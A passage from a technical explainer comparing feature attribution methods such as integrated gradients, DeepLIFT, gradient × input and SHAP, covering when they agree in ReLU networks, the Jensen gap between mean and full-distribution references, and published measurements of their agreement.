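Suppose $x$ and the baseline $b$ lie inside the same activation region. The region is convex, so it also contains the line segment between them. The gradient is $w$ everywhere along this segment, so integrated gradients gives feature $i$ the attribution $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, the same as gradient × (input − baseline).

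DeepLIFT also gives this result. Every unit is either active at both the input and the baseline, with a rescaled slope of 1, or inactive at both, with a rescaled slope of 0. These are the ordinary slopes, so the multiplier is $w_i$.

If every background input also lies in the region, expected gradients and DeepSHAP, which average over these inputs, both give $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. Centered gradient × input gives the same value. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the mean as baseline do too, because the region is convex and so contains the mean.

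Sharing a region is sufficient for agreement but not necessary. In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, DeepLIFT equals integrated gradients however many boundaries the line from the baseline to the input crosses. Two regions can also have the same local weights. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has a boundary at zero but equals $x$ on both sides.

### Why Shapley values need more

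The baseline Shapley value uses the network's outputs at all $2^d$ points that take each coordinate from either $x$ or $b$. These points are the corners of a box, and a convex region can contain the opposite corners $x$ and $b$ without containing the others.

The unit in $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 1)$ is active at both the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(2, -1.5)$. The gradient is $(1, 1)$ at both points, so all the gradient-based methods give $(2, -1.5)$. The unit is inactive at $(0, -1.5)$, one of the two points that combine a baseline coordinate with an input coordinate.

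| Point | Local linear model, $x_1 + x_2 + 1$ | Network output |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$, baseline | 1 | 1 |
| $(2, 0)$ | 3 | 3 |
| $(0, -1.5)$ | −0.5 | 0 |
| $(2, -1.5)$, input | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Changing $x_1$ first adds 2, and changing it second adds 1.5, so its Shapley value is 1.75. The second feature adds −1 or −1.5, depending on the order, so its Shapley value is −1.25. Both pairs of attributions sum to 0.5, the actual change in output.

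The gap comes entirely from the point $(0, -1.5)$, where the network outputs 0.5 more than the local linear model. This point occurs in one of the two orders, so half of that difference moves from the first feature's attribution to the second's. In general, the gap between the Shapley value and $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ is a Shapley value computed from the differences between the network and its local linear model at the mixtures.

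Villani and McBurney state the condition that removes the gap. Their lemma says that the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ if every mixture lies in the same activation region. The proof is the same as for a linear model, because the local linear model gives the output at every mixture. (The proof in the paper's appendix assumes only that $x$ and the baseline share a region, which the example above shows is not enough.)

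The lemma extends to a background distribution because the interventional SHAP value is an average of baseline Shapley values. If the mixtures of $x$ with each background input all stay in the region, then

$$\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mu_i),$$

which is also what the gradient-based methods give. Mixtures of one background input with another do not matter.

Villani and Schoots state this formula for any background distribution inside the region of $x$, but it is false without a condition on the mixtures. If the background inputs in the example are all at $(0, 0)$, their formula gives $(2, -1.5)$, but the SHAP values are $(1.75, -1.25)$. Spreading the background slightly around that point changes the numbers only slightly. Their proof applies the local linear model to the background inputs, but SHAP also evaluates the network at mixtures of those inputs with $x$.

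The mixture condition is also stronger than necessary, because errors can cancel. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 + 1)$ equals 2 at both $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, with both units active and a gradient of zero. At the other two mixtures, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, one unit is inactive and the output is 3. Each feature therefore adds 1 to the output if it changes first and subtracts 1 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is 0, the same as its gradient-based attribution.

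Decision trees avoid the problem because they divide the input space into boxes, and if two inputs lie in the same box, so do all their mixtures. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) contrasts these boxes with the slanted regions of ReLU networks and shows that a piecewise linear network need not have piecewise linear SHAP values. For example, if the network is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $x_2$ is uniform between −1 and 1 in the background data, the average output with only $x_1$ present is $(x_1 + 1)^2/4$ for $x_1$ between −1 and 1. This average is quadratic, although the network is piecewise linear, because more of the mixtures cross the kink as $x_1$ rises.

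### Checking the mixtures

Checking the condition does not require $2^d$ evaluations. Because regions are convex, all the mixtures lie in the region exactly when the whole box does, and one can test the box one layer at a time. In the first layer, a unit with weights $A_i$ and the value $z^b$ at the baseline receives a number between

$$z^b + \sum_i \min\bigl(0,\, A_i(x_i - b_i)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad z^b + \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\, A_i(x_i - b_i)\bigr)$$

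at every point of the box, and it reaches both limits at mixtures. If the limits have the same sign, the unit never switches. If no first-layer unit switches, the second layer also receives weighted sums of the features, and the same test applies with the local weights in place of $A_i$. The check fails at the first unit whose limits have opposite signs. In the example, the limits are $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and $1 + 2 = 3$, so the unit fails.

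When the check fails, the box can still be used to bound the SHAP values. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) does this by computing guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the network's output over the box. Where the resulting SHAP bounds are too loose, the algorithm splits the box in two by fixing one feature as present or absent, then repeats the calculation on each part. For a linear model, the first bounds are exact. For a ReLU network, the algorithm can stop early if each part lies in a single region. In the example, $x_1$ adds between 1.5 and 2. Fixing $x_2$ as present or absent gives exactly 1.5 and 2, whose average is 1.75.

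The largest search space that Boetius and colleagues solved exactly had $2^{64}$ coalitions of squares, from an MNIST image divided into an 8 × 8 grid with an all-zeros baseline. Computing the exact values took only 34 seconds because the algorithm found that the output was constant across many coalitions. The black background probably helped, since removing a square that already equals the baseline changes nothing.

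Tabular datasets with a background of 100 examples were harder. The algorithm found exact values for up to 25 features, whereas a program that enumerates all coalitions ran out of memory beyond 20. For a sonar dataset with 60 features, the algorithm bounded the values to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds, but it could not find tight bounds for three other datasets with fewer features.

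Villani and McBurney also give a general formula for mixtures that lie in different regions. It uses a separate local linear model for each mixture, so it still has a term for every coalition. They expect mixtures to usually lie in different regions, because replacing even one feature will probably move an input into another region.

### Networks without biases

In a ReLU network with no biases, some of the methods always agree at a zero baseline. The constant $c$ in the local linear model is a sum of bias terms, so it is zero. The network is then $f(x) = w \cdot x$ inside each region, and because $w$ is the gradient,

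$$f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x.$$

Gradient × input is therefore complete in these networks, meaning that its attributions sum to the output. It also equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every unit's input by $\alpha$, which changes no signs. The line from zero to $x$ therefore stays in one region, except at zero itself, and the gradient along it is constant.

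DeepLIFT with a zero baseline also gives the same attributions. Every unit has a baseline value of 0, so its rescaled slope is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)/z$, which is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. LRP-0, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, uses this ratio by definition and gives the same result.

Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-0 equals gradient × input even in ReLU networks with biases, although Sarpong and Commey list the equivalence only for bias-free networks. With biases, both methods' attributions sum to $f(x) - c$ rather than $f(x)$, and DeepLIFT generally differs from them because its units no longer have baseline values of zero.

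LRP-0 depends more on the type of unit. For tanh units without biases, Ancona and colleagues show that it still equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline but no longer equals gradient × input. For sigmoid units, they found that it doesn't produce meaningful attributions. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when its input is close to zero, so at $z = 0.01$ the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the slope is never more than 0.25. A few units with small inputs can then dominate the result.

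The baseline Shapley value can still differ. The bias-free network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ outputs 1 at $(2, -1)$, and the four other methods give $(2, -1)$. The mixtures of this input with the zero baseline, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, have outputs of 2 and 0. The first feature therefore adds 2 or 1 and the second adds 0 or −1, depending on their order, so the Shapley values are $(1.5, -0.5)$. With a zero baseline and no biases, $z^b = 0$, so a unit passes the box test only if no two features change its input in opposite directions. Few trained networks are likely to meet this condition, since positive and negative weights usually offset each other within a unit.

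Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, used the bias-free identity to compute integrated gradients with one backward pass. Their proof also covers leaky ReLUs, average pooling and max pooling. To measure the effect of removing the biases, they trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without them. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The gap is the mean relative difference between gradient × input and integrated gradients.

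| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Gap, with biases | Gap, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, and the two methods became practically identical. The small remaining gaps come from approximating the integral with a finite sum.

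The saving in computation matters most when attributions are part of training. In a test on medical survey data, expected gradients needed about 32 background samples per example to match the results of gradient × input on a bias-free network. Hesse and colleagues estimated that using 32 samples would make training a ResNet-50 about 130 times slower.

These were the standard image networks of their time. The result does not extend to transformers, because a softmax's output does not scale with its input. Hesse and colleagues also note that removing biases may hurt some other models more, and that a zero baseline does not suit every application.

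The order of mean-centering and training matters. If one trains a bias-free network on centered data, the mean input is zero, and centered gradient × input equals integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the mean as the baseline. The network must then output 0 for the mean input, so a classifier gives all classes equal probability there.

Centering the inputs of a bias-free network after training does not have this effect, because the first layer then needs a bias of $W\mu$ to keep the predictions the same. For example, let $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with a mean of −1 and an input of 1. The centered network is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde x - 1)$ and the centered input is 2. Gradient × input gives 2, but integrated gradients from the mean gives 1, which is the actual change in output. The agreement at a zero baseline also does not extend to expected gradients, because that method averages over many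 other baselines.

### How often inputs share a region

In small networks, inputs often share a region. Villani and Schoots trained a network with 16 hidden units on two measurements of iris flowers, and all 60 test examples fell into five regions.

In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) measured how often examples share a region in larger networks. If $n$ examples occupy $m$ regions, their redundancy ratio is $(n - m)/n$, which is zero when every example has its own region. For the iris network it would be about 0.92. It was close to zero for well-trained networks of ordinary size on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, so an input and a background example from the same dataset would almost never share a region. Only very narrow networks came close to the iris result. With one narrow hidden layer, the ratio on MNIST was nearly 1, and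 it fell towards zero as the layer widened.

On random inputs, however, the ratio was above 0.8. He and colleagues suggest that training shrinks the regions around the data and leaves those far from it large, and their measurements of region size support this. Distance may also be part of the explanation, because their random inputs came from a ball of radius 1, so no two were more than 2 apart, while two handwritten digits are usually much farther apart.

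Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, counted exactly how many boundaries lie between an input and a baseline, which the redundancy ratio does not show. Each first-layer unit's input changes at a constant rate along the line between them, so the point where it crosses zero is easy to find. These crossings divide the line into pieces, and the same calculation within each piece finds the next layer's crossings. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the line from a black image to a test image had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 linear pieces.

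The gradient is constant on each piece, so adding up the contributions of the pieces gives the exact integrated gradients. Sotoudeh and Thakur used these exact values to test the usual approximation, which takes enough evenly spaced gradients that the attributions sum approximately to the change in output. Attributions that met this criterion were still off by 24% to 45% on average, so a correct total does not guarantee accurate attributions. Getting consistently within 5% of the exact values took about 140 to 270 gradients with the usual sum and about 90 to 220 with the trapezoidal rule, which gives the two endpoints half weight.

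These numbers are far below the number of pieces, so much of the variation between pieces averages out along a line, but a single gradient involves no averaging. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared gradients at original images with gradients on the way to adversarial versions, which are changed slightly to make the network misclassify them. Even over these short distances, the average difference was more than 250%. Gradient × input can therefore differ greatly from integrated gradients when the line crosses many regions.

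The number of pieces also depends on training. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance. Fewer boundaries should make the gradient-based methods' attributions more similar, provided that the local weights do not change more at each boundary.

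## The mean input and the full data distribution

Most of the equalities so far hold between methods that share a single baseline, which mean-centering sets to the mean input. Interventional SHAP instead compares the input with every background input and averages the results. In a nonlinear model, this average can differ from the result of a single comparison with the mean input, so centering alone is not enough to make a gradient-based attribution equal the SHAP value.

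### The Jensen gap

A network with one feature and one ReLU shows the difference. Let $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and let the background values be −1 and 1, equally likely, so their mean is 0.

At $x = 1$, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the baseline Shapley value from the mean all give $f(1) - f(0) = 1$. Centered gradient × input also gives 1, because the slope is 1 and the distance from the mean is 1. The SHAP value is 0.5, the average of the change in output from $x = -1$, which is 1, and the change from $x = 1$, which is 0. Expected gradients also gives 0.5, because it averages the contributions of two lines. The line from −1 to 1 contributes its length times the average slope of $f$ along it, $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, and the line from 1 to 1 contributes 0.

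| Input | Methods that use the mean input | SHAP and expected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $x = -1$ | 0 | −0.5 |

The two columns differ by 0.5 at both inputs. This is the Jensen gap, the difference between the average prediction and the prediction at the average input:

$$\mathbb{E} f(X) - f(\mu).$$

Here the average prediction is 0.5 and the prediction at the mean is 0. By completeness, attributions from the mean sum to $f(x) - f(\mu)$, while SHAP values sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E} f(X)$. The two sums therefore differ by the Jensen gap, $\mathbb{E} f(X) - f(\mu)$, for any model and input. By Jensen's inequality, this gap is never negative for a convex function such as a ReLU.

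The gap depends on where the data lie relative to the kink. If a ReLU's input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the gap is about 0.40 when the mean is on the kink and less than 0.01 when it is two standard deviations away. In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, the network's gap is the sum of the units' gaps, each multiplied by the unit's output weight. These weights can be positive or negative, so the gaps may partly cancel.

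When the explained inputs come from the background distribution, each feature's SHAP values average to zero, as $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ does in a linear model. The same is true of expected gradients. This happens because swapping an input with its baseline reverses the sign of every attribution, both for integrated gradients and for the baseline Shapley value, and every pair occurs in both directions. Attributions from the mean do not always average to zero. In the example, 0.5 and −0.5 average to zero, but the attributions from the mean, 1 and 0, average to 0.5, which is the Jensen gap.

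### An exact formula for quadratic models

For a quadratic model, we can calculate the difference for each feature. Let $\delta = x - \mu$ be the input's distance from the mean, $g$ the gradient at $x$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the background. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which is constant here.

Start with one background input $X$. By the midpoint rule, integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value both equal the distance from $X$ times the gradient halfway between $X$ and $x$. That gradient is $g - \tfrac12 H(x - X)$, so feature $i$ gets

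$$(x_i - X_i)\,g_i - \tfrac12\,(x_i - X_i)\,\bigl(H(x - X)\bigr)_i.$$

Now average over $X$. The first part becomes $g_i\delta_i$. The second part contains products $(x_i - X_i)(x_j - X_j)$, and the average of such a product is $\delta_i\delta_j + \Sigma_{ij}$. The result is

$$\phi_i = g_i\delta_i \;-\; \tfrac12\,\delta_i(H\delta)_i \;-\; \tfrac12\,(H\Sigma)_{ii}.$$

The first term is centered gradient × input. The first two terms sum to integrated gradients from the mean, which equals the baseline Shapley value from the mean. All three terms sum to the interventional SHAP value, which equals expected gradients.

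For example, let $f(x) = x^2$, with a background mean of 1 and a variance of 4. At $x = 3$, the gradient is 6 and the distance from the mean is 2, so centered gradient × input gives 12. The second derivative is 2. Subtracting half the second derivative times the squared distance, which is 4, gives 8, or $f(3) - f(1)$. Subtracting half the second derivative times the variance, which is also 4, gives 4, the difference between $f(3) = 9$ and the average prediction of 5.

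The third term does not depend on $x$, so replacing the mean with the full distribution shifts a feature's attribution by the same amount for every input. This constant can still change the conclusion a user draws from an explanation. Suppose a model of health risk uses $(x - \mu)^2$, where $x$ is blood sugar, because low and high values are both dangerous. For a patient with exactly average blood sugar, the first two terms are zero, so every method that uses the mean gives the feature an attribution of zero. The SHAP value is minus the variance, which reflects that this patient's blood sugar puts the risk below average.

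*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes the same problem with an all-zeros baseline. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but integrated gradients would give it an attribution of zero. The problem remains if the baseline is the mean, because a blood sugar level equal to the mean then gets an attribution of zero.

The third terms sum over the features to minus the Jensen gap. For a quadratic model, the gap is $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$. Individual terms can be large even when the gap is zero. For $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ with equal variances $\sigma^2$, the gap is zero, but using the full distribution instead of the mean input lowers the first attribution by $\sigma^2$ and raises the second by the same amount.

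The formula does not apply to ReLU networks. Their second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they do not exist. The last two terms would therefore be zero even in the one-ReLU example, where the true difference is 0.5.

### When the mean can replace the distribution

The third term of the formula has two sources:

$$(H\Sigma)_{ii} = H_{ii}\,\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} H_{ij}\,\Sigma_{ij}.$$

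The first term is the model's curvature in the feature times the feature's variance. The second term is the strength of each interaction times the covariance of the two features. If the model has interactions but no curvature in any single feature, and the features are uncorrelated, both terms are zero and the mean input can replace the full data distribution.

This extends to all multilinear functions if the background features are independent. No feature appears in a multilinear term with a power above one, and the average of a product of independent variables is the product of their averages. For every coalition $S$, then,

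$$\mathbb{E}\,f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) = f(x_S, \mu_{\text{rest}}).$$

The coalition values are the same for both references, so the Shapley values are also the same. Integrated gradients from the mean also gives these values, because it matches the baseline Shapley value on multilinear functions. Centered gradient × input generally does not give them, because it counts every interaction more than once.

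An example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows the error from correlated features. The model is $f(x) = x_1x_2$, and the background is $(0, 0)$ half the time and $(1, 1)$ the other half. The mean is $(½, ½)$ and the covariance between the features is ¼. For the input $(1, 1)$, the three terms of the formula are ½, −⅛ and −⅛ for each feature.

| Method | Each feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Centered gradient × input | 1/2 | 1 |
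| Integrated gradients or baseline Shapley value from the mean | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| SHAP or expected gradients, independent features with the same means | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| SHAP or expected gradients, actual background | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A direct calculation confirms the last row. Each feature gets ½ against $(0, 0)$ and 0 against $(1, 1)$, so using the mean gives an error of ⅛ per feature, which is half the covariance.

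Sundararajan and Najmi used this background to show that drawing each feature separately from its own column, as an earlier method did, differs from drawing whole rows. Separate draws make the features independent and lower the average prediction from 0.5 to 0.25. Software that shuffles columns one by one therefore computes the values in the third row of the table instead of the fourth.

Independence has two meanings in this literature. The interventional SHAP value, by definition, draws the absent features independently of the present ones. Replacing the distribution with the mean instead requires the absent features to be independent of one another in the background. Zero covariance is enough for products of two features, but not for longer products. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and each equals −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $X_3 = X_1X_2$. Every pair of these features is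 independent and all the means are zero, yet the product of the three is always 1. For the model $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, the mean baseline gives each feature ⅓, while SHAP gives each 0 because the prediction equals the average prediction over the background.

Lundberg and Lee made the same replacement in two steps. They first assumed that the features are independent, then moved the average inside the model by assuming that the model is linear. When the features are independent, the second step also works for a multilinear model, which is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. It can fail if the model is nonlinear in even one feature, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ shows.

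### Expected gradients and interventional SHAP

Expected gradients and interventional SHAP average over the same background inputs, so they agree whenever integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value agree with each of those inputs as the baseline. This holds for any sum of an additive and a multilinear function, which includes all quadratic functions. Correlations between features make no difference, because the two methods agree for each complete background input before averaging.

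Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, use the additive case to find out which explanations hold for all models that fit a dataset about equally well. If $f$ is a constant plus a sum of functions $h_j(x_j)$, and the whole dataset of $N$ examples is the background, both methods give feature $j$

$$h_j(x_j) - \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_j\bigl(x_j^{(n)}\bigr).$$

Laberge and colleagues describe additive models as the only ones for which feature attribution is unambiguous. These two methods also agree on multilinear models. Even for an additive model, however, the attribution depends on the choice of reference. With the mean as baseline, the attribution is $h_j(x_j) - h_j(\mu_j)$, which differs from the formula above whenever $h_j$ has a Jensen gap.

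Outside this class, averaging over baselines does not generally remove the difference between the two methods. One example is $f(x) = x_1x_2^2$, where each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. The mean input is $(0, 0)$. The average prediction and the prediction at the mean are both 0, so the Jensen gap is zero. At $(1, 1)$, the attributions from any complete method must therefore sum to 1.

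| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from the mean | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Baseline Shapley value from the mean | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Expected gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Interventional SHAP value | 1 | 0 |

All four methods disagree. In the data, $x_2^2$ is always 1, so changing $x_2$ from one observed value to another never changes the output. SHAP evaluates the model only at observed values of each feature, so it assigns $x_2$ zero credit. Expected gradients also uses points between those values. On the line from $(-1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$, $x_2$ passes through values where $x_2^2$ is less than 1, and the model's slope there gives $x_2$ some of the credit. Whether that credit is justified depends on whether $x_2$ can take values between −1 and 1, which it cannot if it is a yes-or-no answer coded as −1 and 1.

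Replacing the mean with the full distribution corrects the reference, but it does not remove the difference between moving all features together and moving them one at a time.

### The averaging in DeepSHAP

The two references have led to two methods with almost the same name. Lundberg and Lee's original Deep SHAP uses the mean input as its reference, and they stated that it approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the network is linear. Real networks are not linear, so this version includes the Jensen gap. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ in the example above, it gives an attribution of 1 at $x = 1$ instead of 0.5.

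Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, called the mean reference a problem in the original formulation. They instead averaged the attributions computed with each background input as the reference, because the interventional SHAP value is itself an average of baseline Shapley values. In the later journal version, Chen and colleagues add that the original description was so brief that it is hard to know exactly how the method worked.

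For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, DeepLIFT gives 1 from the baseline −1 and 0 from the baseline 1, so the correction recovers the SHAP value of 0.5 exactly. With several features, averaging corrects the total but not the Rescale rule's errors. In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, DeepSHAP equals expected gradients, so it matches SHAP only where expected gradients does. In deeper networks, DeepSHAP may match neither expected gradients nor SHAP.

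The correction also takes more computation, since the network needs a backward pass for each background input instead of one for the mean. Chen and colleagues found that 1,000 background inputs gave consistent attributions. Expected gradients needs a similar amount of computation. Sturmfels and colleagues observe that it converges more slowly than integrated gradients with the same number of gradients, because the sample must cover both the baselines and the points on the line from each baseline to the input.

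### References with a neutral prediction

Another way to remove the Jensen gap, besides averaging over the whole background, is to choose the reference by its prediction, as Hentschel (2026) proposes in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*. On this view, an explanation should show why the model predicts $f(x)$ rather than a neutral value $f_0$, the best prediction without information about the case. For regression, $f_0$ is the mean outcome.

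In a nonlinear model, the mean input usually does not produce the neutral prediction, and many other inputs do. Hentschel's method averages integrated gradients over the realistic ones among them. Because few training examples have a prediction of exactly $f_0$, it works with weights:

1. Compute how far each training example's prediction is from $f_0$.
2. Give each example a weight that falls off with this distance along a bell-shaped curve. A narrow curve concentrates the weight on nearly neutral examples.
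3. Adjust the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average prediction is exactly $f_0$.
4. Compute integrated gradients from each example and take the weighted average.

Hentschel argues that attributions computed with the mean input as the baseline sum to the wrong total, while expected gradients gets the total right but divides it incorrectly among the features ("right gap, wrong allocation"). The first criticism follows directly from the Jensen gap, but the second depends on accepting the neutral examples as the correct comparison group.

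A synthetic regression shows both differences. The model is $f(x) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, and the features are independent standard normal variables. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction at the mean input is 1. Hentschel averaged the attributions over a million inputs.

| Reference for integrated gradients | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Full distribution (expected gradients) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
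| Neutral examples | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.00 |

The model is quadratic, so the three-term formula predicts the first difference. The second derivative in $x_1$ is 2 and the variance is 1, which shifts the attribution of $x_1$ by exactly 1. The zeros in the second row would appear for any model and any distribution, because expected gradients always average to zero over their own background. Hentschel attributes them to the symmetry of the data, which isn't needed. The third row is not zero because the neutral examples have an average $x_2$ of 0.44, so a typical input has a lower $x_2$ than its reference.

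Neutral references also vary less. In this example, expected gradients needs 3.83 times as many background inputs to reach the same precision.

On trained networks, the choice of reference made less difference. Hentschel trained a network with two hidden layers on small images of handwritten digits and ranked the pixels by their average absolute attribution. The rankings from the mean image and the full distribution had a correlation of 0.995, and each had a correlation of about 0.99 with the ranking from the neutral reference. The ranking from an all-black baseline reached only about 0.75. Individual explanations differed more. The most important pixel was the same as under the neutral method in 55% of images for expected gradients and 59% for the mean image.

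For a network that predicts the logarithm of house prices in Ames, Iowa, the average prediction on the training data was 11.989 and the prediction at the mean input was 11.948. The difference, a Jensen gap of 0.041, corresponds to about 4% of a house's price. Feature rankings over the whole dataset again correlated above 0.99, but the most important feature differed from the neutral method's for 17% to 20% of houses. The neutral method needed 123 background houses and 1.5 seconds to explain 1,000 predictions, while expected gradients took 18.7 seconds with 1,000 background houses.

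These results suggest that using a poor baseline, such as a black image, matters much more than choosing between the mean and the full data distribution, at least for overall rankings. However, both networks are small, and Hentschel describes the housing model as close to linear.

*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) applies the same idea to SHAP. Standard SHAP software takes a set of equally weighted background rows, so this version selects a fixed number of training examples with predictions near $f_0$. It then slides this window of predictions up or down until the average is as close to neutral as possible. The user can pass the selected rows to existing software without changing the algorithm.

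The main practical benefit of the neutral background is that selecting it involves no random draw, so it gives the same result every time. On the digit network, Hentschel drew 1,000 random backgrounds of 100 images each. The attributions differed between draws by about 10% of their typical size, and two draws shared on average 92% of their ten most important pixels.

A SHAP result that is the same on every run can still be inaccurate. The synthetic regression is additive, so SHAP and integrated gradients agree from every background input. Both of Hentschel's papers estimate the same neutral reference, but the average $x_2$ among neutral examples is 0.44 in the calculation with a million observations and about 0.56 in the SHAP background of 101 rows. Repeating the SHAP calculation would not reveal this error, because it would use the same rows. Hentschel acknowledges that uncertainty from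 the training sample remains.

For classifiers, the neutral prediction can be defined in more than one way. The paper on integrated gradients averages the predicted probabilities and converts the result to logits, while the SHAP paper averages the logits directly. Suppose two equally common inputs have predicted probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.745. Averaging the logits, 0 and about 4.6, gives 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91. The difference is another Jensen gap, which comes from the function that converts logits to probabilities.

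### The case for the full background

If neutral means the model's average prediction, the full background is already neutral on average. Hentschel accepts this in the SHAP paper but argues for neutral examples on the grounds that each reference input should also be neutral individually. The full background includes inputs with predictions far above and far below $f_0$, which cancel only in the average.

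In linear models, that requirement can break the agreement that mean-centering provides. Let $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, and let the background inputs be $(0, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, equally likely. The average prediction is 2, and only $(2, 0)$ has that prediction, so it is the neutral reference. For the input $(2, 2)$, SHAP with the full background gives $(2/3, 4/3)$, which is each feature's weight times its distance from the mean. The neutral reference gives $(0, 2)$. Hentschel notes that the two agree for linear models with normally distributed features but not in general.

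A neutral background also depends on the model. If a bank compares two credit models, each would have its own group of neutral applicants, so a difference between the explanations could come from the models or from the groups. With the full background, both explanations use the same applicants.

Sturmfels and colleagues give a different argument for using the training data, based on what it means for a feature to be missing. Assuming that an unknown pixel is black adds information, whereas assuming that it follows the data distribution does not. Supervised learning already assumes that the training examples are drawn from that distribution, so they are a natural sample of what the missing value could have been.

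They also altered the MNIST digits so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the class, and trained a network that relied on this corner. Expected gradients with the training data as background highlighted the corner. A black baseline would necessarily give the corner zero attribution for the digit 0, because the corner was black in those images.

Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how quickly the network's output for the correct class fell. The training distribution and uniform random noise did better than most other references. When the researchers instead removed a box around the center of each attribution map, all the references performed about equally, and only slightly better than random maps. They concluded that no reference had proved best, partly because removing pixels produces images unlike any the network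 has seen.

The strongest objection to the full background is that it may include irrelevant comparisons. Chen and colleagues regard the whole training set as a natural default but suggest narrower groups for some questions. They cluster people by meaningful features that nobody can change, such as age and sex, and compare each person with the members of the nearest cluster. In their mortality study, explanations that compared older men with other older men did better on a removal test than explanations that compared them with the general population. The test favours the narrower background because it replaced features with the average values for older men, but comparing older men with their peers was also the purpose of the explanation.

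Such a group has its own mean and its own Jensen gap. If the model is closer to linear within the group than across the whole population, the gap is smaller and the group's mean is a better substitute for its full distribution. For a quadratic model, if every variance and covariance in the group is a quarter of its population value, the error from using the mean is also a quarter as large, as the third term of the formula shows.

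## How closely the methods agree on trained networks

Trained networks rarely meet the conditions for exact equality, so only experiments can show how far apart the attributions are. Published figures range from near-perfect agreement to rank correlations of about 0.4, in large part because researchers compared different things and measured agreement differently.

### Removing groups of features

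In a linear model, removing a group of features lowers the output by the sum of the group's attributions. Ancona and colleagues call this property Sensitivity-n, where n is the number of features in the group, and measured how close trained networks come to it.

For each input and group size, the experiment set 100 random groups of features to zero, one group at a time. The correlation between the change in output and the group's summed attributions was then averaged over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. The networks included small classifiers of handwritten digits, a much larger image classifier called Inception V3, and two classifiers of film reviews.

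On a very shallow film-review network, all the methods were equivalent, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every group size. That network had learned a nearly linear function, in which each word contributed regardless of its context. On most of the other networks, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT stayed very close. DeepLIFT diverged only on an LSTM, whose gates multiply hidden values. Close agreement did not make the methods accurate, since on Inception V3 all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a feature's effect.

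The number of pixels deleted also affected which method looked best. On a digit network with sigmoid units, Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels in two orders, one ranked by the effect of removing each pixel alone and the other by integrated gradients. The first order lowered the output faster at the start, but after about 20 deletions the second had lowered it more. They attribute this to several pixels in the middle of the image that had little effect when removed individually but a large effect when removed together.

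These experiments used zero as the reference for both the attributions and the removals, so they could not reveal disagreements caused by the choice of reference.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that popular attribution methods often differed on which features mattered most to a prediction on real datasets. They called this the disagreement problem and measured it using ranks, for example by comparing how two methods ordered the features.

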